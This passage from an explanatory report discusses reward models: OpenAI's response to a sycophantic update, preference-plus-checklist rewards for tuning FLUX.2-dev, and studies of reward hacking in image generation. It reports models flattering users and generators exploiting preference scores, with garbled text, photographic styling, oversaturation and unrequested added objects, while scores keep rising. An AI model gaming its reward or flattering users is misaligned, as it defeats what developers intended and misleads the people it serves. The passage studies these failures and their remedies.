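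OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testing, offer some updates to volunteers first, and emphasise users' long-term satisfaction more when collecting feedback.

The favourable user trial suggests that the ratings signal may have predicted immediate approval quite well, and that the problem was relying on immediate approval. But it's unclear how much a reward model contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no results for the separate changes. It also didn't say whether a learned reward model converted the ratings into scores, or what the main signal was. To find out how much a reward model contributed, the company would have had to train a version of the update for every combination of changes, which means eight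 versions for even three changes, and then compare a learned score with direct use of the ratings.

### Generators of images

Reward models have also been tested outside language, in image generation, where they often differ greatly from the generators they train. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from Qwen3.6-27B, a language model that can also process images. They trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on about 5 million human votes comparing images from more than 100 generators, then used it to tune the image generator FLUX.2-dev.

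Ban and colleagues report that during tuning with this reward model alone, the score kept rising, but the images' actual quality soon stopped improving and then declined. The same pattern appeared with PickScore, a public preference model, and in the overoptimisation experiments on text.

Their remedy keeps the preference score and adds two scores from written checklists, one for whether the image contains what the prompt asked for and one for unwanted additions. Further checks look for known ways of exploiting the preference model, such as adding garbled text or making a requested cartoon look like a photograph. If an image fails one of these checks, any above-average preference score drops to zero, which is the average. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average would therefore drop to zero, while one 0.5 below average would keep its score. Passing the checks adds nothing to the reward.

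People then compared images on Arena's public leaderboard without knowing which generator had made them. The tuned FLUX.2-dev scored 1202, against 1133 for the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Tuning raised a second generator, Ideogram-4, from 1204 to 1224, which corresponds to winning about 53%. Preferences learned from votes on other systems' images can evidently improve a generator in a way that new voters notice.

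These votes don't show how much the preference model contributed, because both generators were tuned on the combined reward and the researchers also averaged the weights of several tuned versions. The test was also favourable, because most of the researchers work at Arena and its platform supplied both the training votes and the final judgements. The reward model had therefore learned the preferences of much the same public that later judged the results.

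Other work on images gives clearer examples of reward models that fail to reflect what people see. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images in which people judged that one image had a visible fault, such as a duplicated limb, and the other did not. HPS, a widely used human preference model, scored the image without the fault higher in only 53% of pairs. A generator tuned on HPS produced oversaturated pictures with distorted objects. Hong and colleagues judged their tuned generators with automatic measures and by inspecting images, not with a human trial. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a generator tuned on HPSv3, a later version of HPS. Asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the generator added a person the prompt had not requested, and the image still scored highly. People can easily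 spot faults like these, so these failures differ from those in the trials on text, where the raters themselves made mistakes.

### Where learned scores remain in use

Developers now often combine learned preference scores with other rewards. OpenAI said in May 2025 that its reinforcement learning used signals from many sources to reward answers that were correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written principles and liked by users. It didn't say which of these signals came from learned models. *Nemotron-Cascade*, discussed earlier, used separate reward models in 2025.

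Rewards based on automatic checks are most useful where answers are objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming. Developers of image generators can use similar checks for narrow tasks, such as an object detector to confirm that a requested object is present or text recognition to confirm that a sign has the right words. Written rubrics extend this approach to requests with no single correct answer by having a language model answer specific questions about the output. In Ban and colleagues' system, the preference model still judges overall appeal, and its score has the same weight as each checklist score.

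A checkable reward can also be a poor proxy, as the two simple tests in Wen and colleagues' programming task were.

The move to rubrics and checks doesn't show that a learned score can't represent what people want. Programs take little compute to run and need no new votes, and a developer can correct a rubric as soon as a generator exploits it, without retraining a reward model. Ban and colleagues attribute their preference model's blind spots to votes that contain little information about details such as a missing object. The voters may also have overlooked those details, in which case the model learned their preferences correctly.

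Their system provides some evidence against a representational limit. The preference model starts from Qwen3.6-27B, which is also the judge that answers the checklist questions, so the same language model can apparently recognise missing objects when asked about them directly. However, the judge answers about 18 questions per prompt on requested content alone, while the preference model has to produce its score in a single pass. One could test whether this difference matters by training the preference model on additional pairs that differ only in a missing object, then checking whether its score penalises the omission.
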